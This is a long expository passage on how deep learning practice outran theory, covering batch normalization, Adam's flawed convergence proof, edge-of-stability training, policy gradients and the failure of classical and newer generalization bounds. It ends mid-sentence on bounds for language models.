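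The same noise prevented the ordinary network from training at all, so severe shifts can do harm. But batch normalization evidently doesn't help by removing them. The researchers also measured the shift more directly, as the change in a layer's slopes when all the earlier layers update. Batch normalization often left the shift unchanged or made it worse.

They proposed that batch normalization smooths the loss surface, so that the slope changes less from one point to the next and engineers can take longer steps. By their measure, slopes early in training were nearly a hundred times more predictable in normalized networks, and they proved under certain assumptions that normalization has a smoothing effect. Other kinds of normalization that did not stabilize the distributions worked about as well. There are other explanations for why batch normalization helps. *Exponential convergence rates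 for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the speed to training the length and direction of each weight vector separately, and *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work suggesting that normalization makes residual networks rely on shorter paths early in training. All of these explanations may be partly right.

In this case, a theoretical idea did come first and engineers acted on it, but the idea was probably false. Ioffe and Szegedy's success is better evidence that trying plausible things works than that their idea was right.

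### Adam and the proof that failed

Adam, the optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, adjusts the step size for each parameter. It keeps a running average *m* of recent slopes and a running average *v* of recent squared slopes, and moves the parameter by

−learning rate × *m* / √*v*

Parameters with consistently large slopes take relatively smaller steps. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly *m* and *v* forget the past.

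Adam grew out of AdaGrad, a 2011 method with a proven theoretical guarantee. Both divide their steps by the size of past slopes, but AdaGrad accumulates the full history of slopes, so its steps keep shrinking, and on neural networks they shrink too soon. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and a student replaced the full history with a running average in RMSProp, which they never formally published, and Adam later did the same. The running average made the method useful for deep learning, but the guarantee no longer held.

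Nobody noticed the problem at first, because Kingma and Ba's paper contained a convergence proof. The proof was meant to show that average regret falls to zero, where regret is the difference between the optimizer's total loss and that of the best single fixed value, chosen with hindsight. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, traced the error in the proof to an assumption that the learning rate divided by √*v* never rises. The assumption holds for AdaGrad, but Adam's *v* is a running average that falls whenever past large slopes lose weight in it, which raises the effective learning rate.

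Their counterexample has a single parameter *x*, confined to the range from −1 to 1, and three losses that repeat forever: C*x*, −*x* and −*x*, with C greater than 2. Take C = 3. The three losses add up to *x*, so the best value is −1. Set β₁ to 0, so that Adam uses only the current slope, and β₂ to 0.1, so that each new *v* is 0.1 times the old one plus 0.9 times the squared slope. After a few rounds *v* settles into a cycle, and the moves, in multiples of the learning rate, are these:

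| Slope | *v* | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Whole round | | +0.68 | −1 |

The large slope is the informative one, but it immediately increases *v*, so Adam shrinks it to about the size of the others. By the next step, its effect on *v* has mostly faded. Adam drifts to +1, the worst possible value, and stays there.

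Engineers don't set β₂ to 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues proved that similar examples exist for the settings in common use. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the result to every setting of β₁ and β₂, using the same three-step pattern with C just above 2. It also extended the result to relatives of Adam, including AdamW and Muon. Language model developers have relied on Adam or AdamW throughout, including for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which all used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

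Reddi's group proposed a simple repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest *v* so far instead of the current one, so the effective learning rate cannot rise in the same way. The group proved a guarantee for it and reported better results than Adam's on a few small problems. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), an earlier version of the paper won one of three best paper awards at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Yet Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam is still more widely used. Theorists did find a use for AMSGrad. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) describes it as widely used for understanding why methods like Adam succeed.

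The most likely reason is that practitioners rarely encounter the failure. Under Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, Adam moves the wrong way at GPT-3's settings only if C is between 2 and about 2.003, where the opposing slopes almost exactly cancel. The slopes also nearly cancel in the example that Reddi's group ran with realistic settings, which has one slope of 1,010 against a hundred of −10. Reddi's group constructed its counterexamples to defeat settings fixed in advance, whereas engineers choose settings for the problem they have. Theorists have since proved that Adam can converge when the settings are chosen that way. AMSGrad also has an obvious drawback, since a single unusually large slope can shrink a parameter's steps for the rest of training.

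So Adam worked without a valid proof, and the discovery that its proof was wrong barely affected its use. The worst-case guarantee was meant to cover hostile sequences of losses, which seldom arise in training on ordinary data.

### Training at the edge of stability

Classical optimization theory also advises keeping the learning rate below a limit, and here engineers do better by ignoring the advice. As in the one-weight example, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature L diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/L. With more parameters, the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit. If a bowl has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other, the limit is 2/20, or 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.11, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom in the steep direction by 1 − 0.11 × 20, or −1.2. That distance grows 38-fold in 20 steps, so the run fails even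 though the shallow direction would converge.

In a neural network, the sharpness, or largest curvature at the current point, takes the place of L, and the classical advice is to keep it below 2 divided by the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training a small image network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, as in the bowl, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

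In the bowl, the loss would have kept rising, but in the network it began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit for the rest of training. When the researchers lowered the learning rate during a run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness rose to the new limit and stopped there. They found the same behavior across many architectures, including a transformer.

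Staying within the classical limit would have made training much slower. In one standard image network, the sharpness would have risen from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if nothing had held it back, so a safe learning rate would have had to stay below 0.0009, and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, far above the safe limit, training took 329 steps. In tests, a fixed learning rate chosen from the initial sharpness also easily outperformed the textbook rule of resetting the rate to 1 divided by the sharpness at every step.

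The theorem about bowls is still correct, and it gives the limit at which the sharpness stops rising. The mistake was to infer that networks would behave like bowls. Many convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below the limit or that every step lowers the loss, and neither is true at the learning rates engineers prefer. The sharpness settles at a predictable value only when the computer uses all the training data at every step. With small random batches it doesn't, though larger learning rates still push it down.

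Theorists have since worked out why the network recovers. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee call the mechanism self-stabilization, and a loss with two parameters is enough to see the idea:

loss = ½*sx*² − *cs*

Here *s* is roughly the curvature along *x*, and *c* is a small positive constant. The slope of the loss with respect to *s* is ½*x*² − *c*, so gradient descent raises *s* while *x* is near zero. Once *s* passes the limit, *x* swings more and more widely, until the slope becomes positive and gradient descent lowers *s*. The curvature then drops below the limit, the swings die down, and the cycle begins again. A pure bowl has no such feedback because its curvature is fixed.

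Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analyzed another simple function in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* and showed why training ends with the sharpness just under the limit. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies the mathematics of systems whose behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. The self-stabilization theory assumes that sharpness tends to rise, and this tendency is harder to explain. Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, list the edge of stability among the empirical laws of deep learning. Engineers had been training networks in this regime long before anyone described it.

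### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A theorem contributed more to the reasoning models that have appeared since 2024 than to the other components. Developers give a language model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests, let it work through them at length, and reward correct results. But gradient descent needs slopes, and a checker that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't provide them.

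The policy gradient theorem gets around this. Suppose the model gives answer *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the checker awards it the reward R(*a*). The average reward is the sum of *p*(*a*) × R(*a*) over all possible answers. From calculus, the slope of *p* equals *p* times the slope of log *p*, and therefore

slope of the average reward = average of [R(*a*) × slope of log *p*(*a*)]

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the model produces, so developers can estimate it from a sample. They need slopes only for the model's probabilities, not for the checker. Ronald Williams published a training method based on this identity in 1992. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and his colleagues proved a more general version at the end of that decade.

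In practice, developers usually subtract the average reward first, which makes the estimate less noisy. If 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are correct, the average is 0.2. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of 0.8 and each wrong one −0.2, so the update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 10 are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

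In that last case, the old theorem was not enough. The method can only reinforce successes that already happen, so it depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes gets hard problems right. The theorem gives the direction of each update, but researchers had to train models to find out how many samples a large language model would need and whether this training would teach it to reason at length. Douglas told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked", and that people had conclusively shown this only for competitive programming and mathematics.

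It is also unclear how long developers would have taken to find the method without the theorem. Someone who had never heard of it might have let a model attempt each problem many times, kept the correct solutions and trained the model to imitate them. For a single problem, with fresh attempts for each update, this gives an update in the same direction as the formula without the subtraction, though its size may differ. The theorem also provides a principled way to learn from wrong attempts and shows that the updates point toward a higher average reward. Developers had both for roughly thirty years before they had language models good enough to benefit from them.

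## Why did classical generalization theory fail to predict deep learning?

While engineers were finding the components of modern networks mostly by trial and error, theorists already had a general account of when a trained model will generalize. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970, consists largely of generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data. For the networks of the 2010s, these limits were far above 100%. Engineers who followed them would have built much smaller networks.

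### From one classifier to a whole class

Suppose someone fixes a yes-or-no classifier before looking at any data. Its true error is the probability that it gets a random new example wrong. Its error on *n* random examples will usually be close to that, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses is close to one half. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact: with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

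√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 0.6 percentage points.

The calculation does not apply to a trained classifier, because training selects a classifier that does well on those examples. If a million people each guess 20 coin tosses, one of them will probably get all 20 right, and that person will be no better than anyone else at guessing the next toss.

Theorists get around this by proving that the gap is small for every classifier in a class at once, so that it must be small for whichever one training selects. This property is uniform convergence. If the class contains N classifiers, the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most N times the chance for a single one. Replacing δ with δ/N therefore gives a limit that holds for all of them:

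gap ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2*n*)

For a million classifiers and 50,000 examples, this is still only 1.3 points, because it depends on N only through its logarithm. Other bounds of this type also cap the true error at the training error plus a term that grows with the richness of the class and shrinks with the number of examples. The only assumption about the data is that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source.

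### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

A neural network's weights can take infinitely many values, so N is infinite and the formula is useless as it stands. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a set of points. A straight line that gives one label to each side can label three points in a plane in all 8 possible ways, unless the points lie in a row. It can label four points in at most 14 of the 16 possible ways. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

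The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, so for lines in a plane it is 3. In symbols, if Π(*m*) is the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on *m* points, *d* is the largest *m* for which Π(*m*) = 2^*m*. Beyond *d* points, the count grows much more slowly and stays below (e*n*/*d*)^*d*. On 1,000 points, lines can produce fewer than a billion labelings out of about 10³⁰¹. Using this count in place of N, and then refining the argument, gives

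true error ≤ training error + constant × √(*d*/*n*)

as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, explain in their survey of the theory.

The VC dimension is often close to the number of parameters, but it doesn't have to be. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(α*x*), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For ReLU networks, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers times a logarithm. The parameter count therefore tends to understate the VC dimension.

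Rademacher complexity measures richness by how well a class can fit coin tosses. Toss a coin for each training example to give it a label σ of +1 or −1, find the classifier *h* in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of tosses:

R = average over tosses of [ max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ]

If the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", its classifiers can fit the tosses only through a chance surplus of heads or tails, and R is about 0.08 for 100 examples. If the class can match any sequence of tosses, R is 1. Theorists have proved that the largest gap between training and true error in the class is, on average, within constant factors of R, apart from a small correction. A class with R near 1 therefore does contain classifiers whose training error is badly misleading, so the high value is not just a sign of a loose proof.

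### A limit of 570 percentage points

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One network that researchers trained on it, a reduced version of Google's Inception, has 1,649,402 parameters. With the parameter count standing in for the VC dimension and the constant left out, the extra term is

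√(1,649,402 / 50,000) ≈ 5.7

The theorem thus limits the test error to the training error plus 570 percentage points. This bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. The network's actual error was zero on the training images and about 11% on the test images. Reducing the extra term to 10 points would require 165 million training images. Accounting for the number of layers would make the bound even looser, and it remains vacuous in the versions of the theory for more than two categories.

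Classical bounds on test error are too loose even for networks with far fewer parameters than training examples. For a small digit-recognition network with 13,002 parameters and 60,000 training examples, the bound adds √(13,002 / 60,000), or about 47 percentage points, to the training error, although the test error is only 4%.

### Networks that memorize noise

A loose bound might only mean that theorists had not yet found the right measure of richness. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope with a simple experiment. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might count as a truck, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. There was nothing to learn, since the labels no longer had any connection with the images. The networks fitted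 them almost perfectly anyway:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. After training on random labels, they scored about 10% on the test set, as expected from guessing among ten categories. Memorizing the random labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time.

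The researchers also shuffled the images' pixels, using either the same rearrangement for every image or a different one for each, and in another test replaced the pixels with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set. Inception began to converge sooner on random pixels than on random labels, perhaps because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of similar things do. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task.

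A small theorem in the same paper shows why networks can fit noise. A two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights, where *d* now stands for the number of values in each input, can reproduce any labeling of *n* examples. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, this is about 103,000 weights, or 6% of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary SGD finds them.

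These results rule out explaining generalization by the richness of the class alone. A bound based only on richness is the same for a given network and number of examples, whatever the labels are. On random labels, Inception's training error was zero and its test error about 90%, so a valid bound has to allow a gap of at least about 90 points. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. No other measure of the class can fix this, because the class is the same in both cases. Such a measure also can't explain why Inception beat the plain network by 33 points on the true labels, when both had similar numbers of parameters and could memorize all the training examples.

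The memorizing networks came from the same gradient descent with the same settings, so the part of the class that gradient descent reaches must include them, however small or simple that part is. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument against uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced. Uniform stability also depends on the training method and not on the labels, so it can't distinguish learning from memorizing.

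They also tested regularization, techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Classical theory recommends it when the class of models is rich. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 86.03%. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images raised it to 89.31%. On ImageNet, switching off weight decay, image alterations and dropout, which disables random neurons during training, cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. But guessing would give only 0.1%, so most of the network's ability to generalize must have come from something other than these techniques. With weight decay and dropout on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

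When they mixed true and random labels, the networks fitted the mixture perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Perfect fits to noisy data are a problem for generalization bounds in general. Suppose that 10% of labels are unpredictable, so even the best possible classifier has a true error of 10%. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a network that fits its training data perfectly then has a gap of at least 10 points between its training error and its true error, however much data it is trained on. No valid bound on this gap can shrink to zero as the data grows.

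### Bounds that grow with more data

Zhang and colleagues had ruled out bounds that ignore what the network learned, so theorists tried bounds that use the trained weights. LawrenceC (2026), in *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the typical form:

gap ≤ size of the trained weights / (margin × √*n*)

The margin is the network's output for the correct answer minus its highest output for any wrong answer. Networks trained on true labels tended to have smaller weights, by these measures, and larger margins than networks trained on random labels, so a bound based on weight size and margin could in principle be lower for the networks trained on true labels.

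Zhang's group had already found a case where smaller weights did not go with better predictions. They fitted the handwritten digits exactly with a linear method that picks the solution with the smallest weights, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they passed the images through a standard filter first, the error fell to 0.6%, but the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how the new bounds change as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one image at a time, until it classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as *n*^(−0.43), where *n* is the number of training images. But the weights moved further from their starting values as *n* grew, and a measure of how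 strongly the layers amplify their inputs grew in proportion to *n*. These quantities are in the numerator of the bounds, and together they grew faster than the √*n* in the denominator, so the bounds rose as *n*^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data reduces the test error by about 70% but makes the bounds 6.6 times as large.

The older bounds based on counting parameters are also vacuous, but they shrink as the amount of data grows. Theorists made the bounds worse in this respect when they replaced the parameter count with something that seemed more relevant.

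The result depends on the batch size used in training. With batches of 32 images, the bounds did fall with more data, as *n*^(−0.23), but the test error fell faster, as *n*^(−0.44). With the number of training images fixed at 16,384, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds roughly a hundredfold. Smaller batches make SGD noisier, and that noise probably enlarges the weights without hurting the predictions.

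### A case that uniform convergence cannot handle

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, and they built an example to prove that it can fail. Each input has a few signal values and a very large number, D, of noise values. The label *y* is +1 or −1. The signal values are 2*y* times a fixed list of numbers **u**, whose squares add up to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Each noise value is random, with mean 0 and variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each training example. Its signal weights become 2*n* times **u**, and its noise weights become the sum, over the training examples, of each example's noise values times its label.

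The classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. For a new example, the signal contributes 2*n* × 2*y* × 1/*n*, or 4*y*, which has the correct sign. The noise in the new example is independent of the noise in the weights, so its contribution is close to zero when D is much larger than *n*. The classifier therefore labels nearly all new examples correctly.

For a training example, the noise does matter, because the weights contain a copy of it. Multiplying the noise by this copy contributes about 32*y*, for a total of 36*y*. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but leave the signal and labels alone, the total becomes 4*y* − 32*y*, or −28*y*, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

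This altered data set is just as likely to occur as the original, because positive and negative noise values are equally probable. Uniform convergence lets theorists ignore a small fraction of unlucky data sets, but they must ignore the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad data set, and together these are too common to ignore. At least one classifier therefore has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on a data set that the bound must cover, so the bound can't be much below 100%.

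This is still true if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which have nearly perfect test accuracy. Ignoring the classifiers that training never reaches, which theorists had hoped would rescue uniform convergence, therefore does not help in this example.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to distinguish points on a 1,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, because its boundary bulged around each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple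 on a large scale and complicated on a small one. The small complications rarely affect new data, but they make a bound useless if it has to hold for every plausible data set.

The proof is limited to bounds on the gap in both directions, whereas users only care whether true error is higher than training error. However, Nagarajan and Kolter show that even some supposedly one-sided bounds have the same weakness. They did not study training with explicit regularization such as weight decay. The sphere example also depends on the radius chosen, since the network classifies the moved points correctly when the outer radius is 2. And an example built to defeat a method can't prove that the method must fail on photographs or text, which Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge by using the word "may" in their title.

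Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied within the year. They accept that uniform convergence fails when theorists apply it directly to the trained model *h*, and propose applying it to a simpler stand-in, *q*. The average gap of *h* is then the sum of three parts:

[true error of *h* − true error of *q*] + [gap of *q*] + [training error of *q* − training error of *h*]

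Uniform convergence bounds the middle part, and the rest requires other arguments. For one kind of linear regression, the stand-in is the model that the same method would have learned from noiseless training labels. For a problem modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, the stand-in comes from discarding a few bits of information about the training data.

The defense works in these examples, but the mathematicians specified the problem, so they know what the noise is. In their 2021 survey, Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that real networks can also be split into a simple part that predicts and a complicated part that fits the noise without harming the predictions. The proofs they review cover simpler settings, mostly linear models or networks that behave like them. Other researchers had obtained error limits below 100%, the PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, but only for networks they had compressed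 or whose weights they had randomized. LawrenceC concludes that almost a decade after the random-label experiments, nobody has a result that explains why ordinary networks generalize.

### What engineers lost

Theorists had drawn practical advice from the bounds. Sterkenburg and colleagues write that a designer who wants a guarantee must keep the class of models simple or, if the class is rich, accept a worse fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler model. Textbooks taught that a model that is too small misses real patterns, one that is too large fits noise, and the best one lies in between. Bartlett and colleagues write in their survey that, from this point of view, the idea that overparameterization could help "would have seemed completely foolish".

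Engineers who took this advice literally would have built networks that were far too small. To keep √(parameters/examples) within 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, they could have used at most 500 parameters, which is less than one weight for each of the 3,072 values in an image. Engineers who ignored the advice got better results. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had reported by 2015 that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. By 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues were describing it as best practice to choose a network large enough to reach zero training loss easily. They also found that test error can rise and then fall again as models grow, a pattern called double descent.

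But few people took the advice literally. A standard 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which Sterkenburg's group cites, said that designers of learning algorithms rarely use such bounds directly and that the bounds provide "intellectual justification" for common methods. Engineers had been winning competitions with overparameterized networks for years before Zhang and colleagues showed why the bounds could not explain that success. The advice may have discouraged some researchers from trying large networks earlier, but when LeCun complained that the field neglected neural networks, he was talking about convergence proofs, not generalization bounds.

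The greater loss was probably that the theory gave engineers no guidance. In 2016, the small Inception network was 33 points more accurate than the plain one, but the bounds were vacuous for both, so an engineer choosing between them had to train both to find out.

Theorists can fairly reply that they never offered a forecast. The bounds hold for every possible source of data, including sources much harder to learn from than photographs, and no guarantee that general could be much tighter. For any method of choosing a classifier from a class with VC dimension *d*, there is some source of data on which its error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by an amount proportional to √(*d*/*n*). A guarantee of this kind requires a simple class, but a model can generalize well without such a guarantee, so the random-label experiments don't contradict any theorem.

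This reply shows that the mathematics is still correct, but not that it is useful to someone designing a network. A sharper prediction needs an assumption about what makes real images or text easier to learn than the worst case, and classical theory was designed to avoid such assumptions.

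## Can newer generalization theory predict anything useful?

Newer bounds use complexity measures, numbers that theorists usually compute from the trained weights and that should be lower for networks that generalize well. By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of measures but had usually tested each one on only a few networks.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of generalization measures, covering more than 40. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each, 3⁷ or 2,187 in all. Repeat runs and a second dataset, of house-number images, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because differences in that loss would themselves have helped predict which networks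 generalized better.

The researchers then compared the networks in pairs. A measure gets a pair right if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap between training and test error. The score is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect measure scores 1 and a coin flip scores about 0. The best measure scored 0.484, which means it got about 74% of the pairs right. It was a version of sharpness, based on the smallest change to the weights, relative to their size, that raises the training error to 10%. The worst was a bound based on how strongly each layer can amplify its input. It scored −0.537, so its predictions would have been much more accurate if reversed. VC dimension also had a negative score, mainly because deeper networks have a higher VC dimension but generalized better in this experiment.

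Jiang and colleagues also scored the rules of thumb that practitioners had picked up from experience, each on pairs of networks that differed only in the setting it concerns:

| Setting | Rule of thumb for a smaller gap | τ, rule | τ, sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | More | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Depth | Deeper | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Weight decay | More | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Learning rate | Higher | 0.73 | 0.76 |
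| Batch size | Smaller | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Width | Wider | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Optimizer | SGD, then Adam, then RMSProp | −0.06 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The comparison is a little unfair to sharpness because it sets one formula against seven separate rules. But an engineer can apply the rules before training anything, whereas sharpness can only be computed after training, when it is easier to run the network on some test images.

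### Why a good average can mislead

A measure can score well without having much to do with generalization. Jiang and colleagues imagined one that ranks networks by depth alone and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.362 on their data, close to the better real measures, because depth had a large effect on generalization in those networks. Averaging separate scores for the seven hyperparameters corrects for this, lowering the measure's score to 0.11.

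Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) thought that even this kind of average hides too much. A measure that is always right about nine changes to a network and always wrong about a tenth averages 90%, but it can't be capturing what controls generalization. So they judged each measure by its worst result. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as four layers or five, trained ten networks with each setting, and compared all 100 combinations. They left out pairs whose test errors were too close to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that differed in width.

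Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Most correctly predicted that more training data helps, though a few rose with more data in some small networks. The effects of changing depth and width were much harder to predict. One measure was reliable for the change from three layers to four but consistently wrong for the change from four to five.

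This is a severe test. An engineer might be happy with a measure that works nine times out of ten, and some measures came close to that for certain kinds of change. But the results varied between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues found measures that tracked the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, while in the second study, which used somewhat different networks, none did much better than chance. Someone with a new kind of network therefore couldn't tell in advance which measure to trust.

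The measures can also change when generalization doesn't. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the path norm, which adds up the products of the weights along every route through a network and was among the better measures in the 2019 study. For one image network trained on small data sets, the path norm was around 100,000 with SGD and around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm returned to 100,000 or more, but the test error hardly changed.

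### Counting the bits in a model

The most successful of the newer bounds rest on the old idea that a model cannot have memorized much if it can be described in few bits. Suppose someone assigns random labels to 50,000 images in ten categories. Recording the labels takes log₂10, or 3.32, bits per image, which is about 166,000 bits in total. A model that fits into a 5,000-bit file can store only 3% of that. If a model this small gets 90% of the real training labels right, it must be using some regularity in the images, and that regularity will probably hold for new images too.

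The proof changes one step of the classical argument for a finite class. Instead of splitting the allowed failure probability δ equally among the classifiers, theorists can split it unequally, as long as they do so before seeing the data. Let P(*h*) be the share given to classifier *h*, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2*n* )

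A natural choice is to give larger shares to classifiers with shorter descriptions. If *h* takes *k* bits to write down, its share is 2^(−*k*), and ln(1/P(*h*)) is *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. The class can include arbitrarily complicated classifiers, because each one's complexity loosens only its own bound.

As an invented but realistic example, take a network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 images until it makes no training errors. Stored in the usual way, at 32 bits per weight, it takes up 32 million bits, and the formula adds

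√(0.69 × 32,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 14.9

or 1,490 percentage points. Now suppose an engineer compresses the network to 5,000 bits and its training error rises to 10%. With δ at 0.05, the extra term is

√( (0.69 × 5,000 + 3) / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.19

so the true error is at most about 29%, with 95% confidence. That is still loose, but it is no longer vacuous. The guarantee covers only the compressed network, however, and the engineer will probably want to use the original.

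PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to random ones. The theorist draws each weight from a bell curve around its trained value. If the network still works when the curves are wide, the weights need little precision and so take fewer bits to describe. The Kullback–Leibler divergence then replaces the term ln(1/P(*h*)). It measures how far the curves have shifted and narrowed relative to curves chosen before training.

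Bounds of this kind can be tight for a network trained on true labels and vacuous for the same network trained on random labels, so the random-label experiments don't rule them out.

### From digits to language models

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first meaningful generalization bounds for modern overparameterized networks. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then used gradient descent again to find the distribution over weights with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. For six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the randomized networks had test errors of about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should have been. But the bounds did not identify the best network, which had the lowest test error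 but the second-highest bound.

Language models posed two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, since a model can give almost zero probability to the correct next word, and the words in a document are not independent examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by mixing a little random guessing into every prediction, and the second by treating each document as a single example. This left few examples, so they had to compress GPT-2, a 2019 model, very heavily during training. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, while the ordinary version predicted far better but had a vacuous bound.

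A year later, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used the mathematics of dependent sequences to count every token (a word or piece of a word) as an example. Having 1.2 trillion tokens let them use much larger files. They rounded the weights of Meta's Llama 2 models, which people used in practice, to 2 bits each and obtained bounds of 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion. Random guessing would give 14.97.

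These bounds rank models in the wrong order for anyone choosing one, because larger models get worse bounds. Larger Llama models had a lower training loss, but ten times as many parameters make the file about ten times as long and the extra term about three times as large, and that increase outweighs the lower loss. The bounds for three sizes of GPT-2 also rose with size. All these bounds cover only contexts from the training text, with the next token drawn afresh, so they don't guarantee anything about a new document.

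Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the way the penalty depends on file size. In their bound, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most

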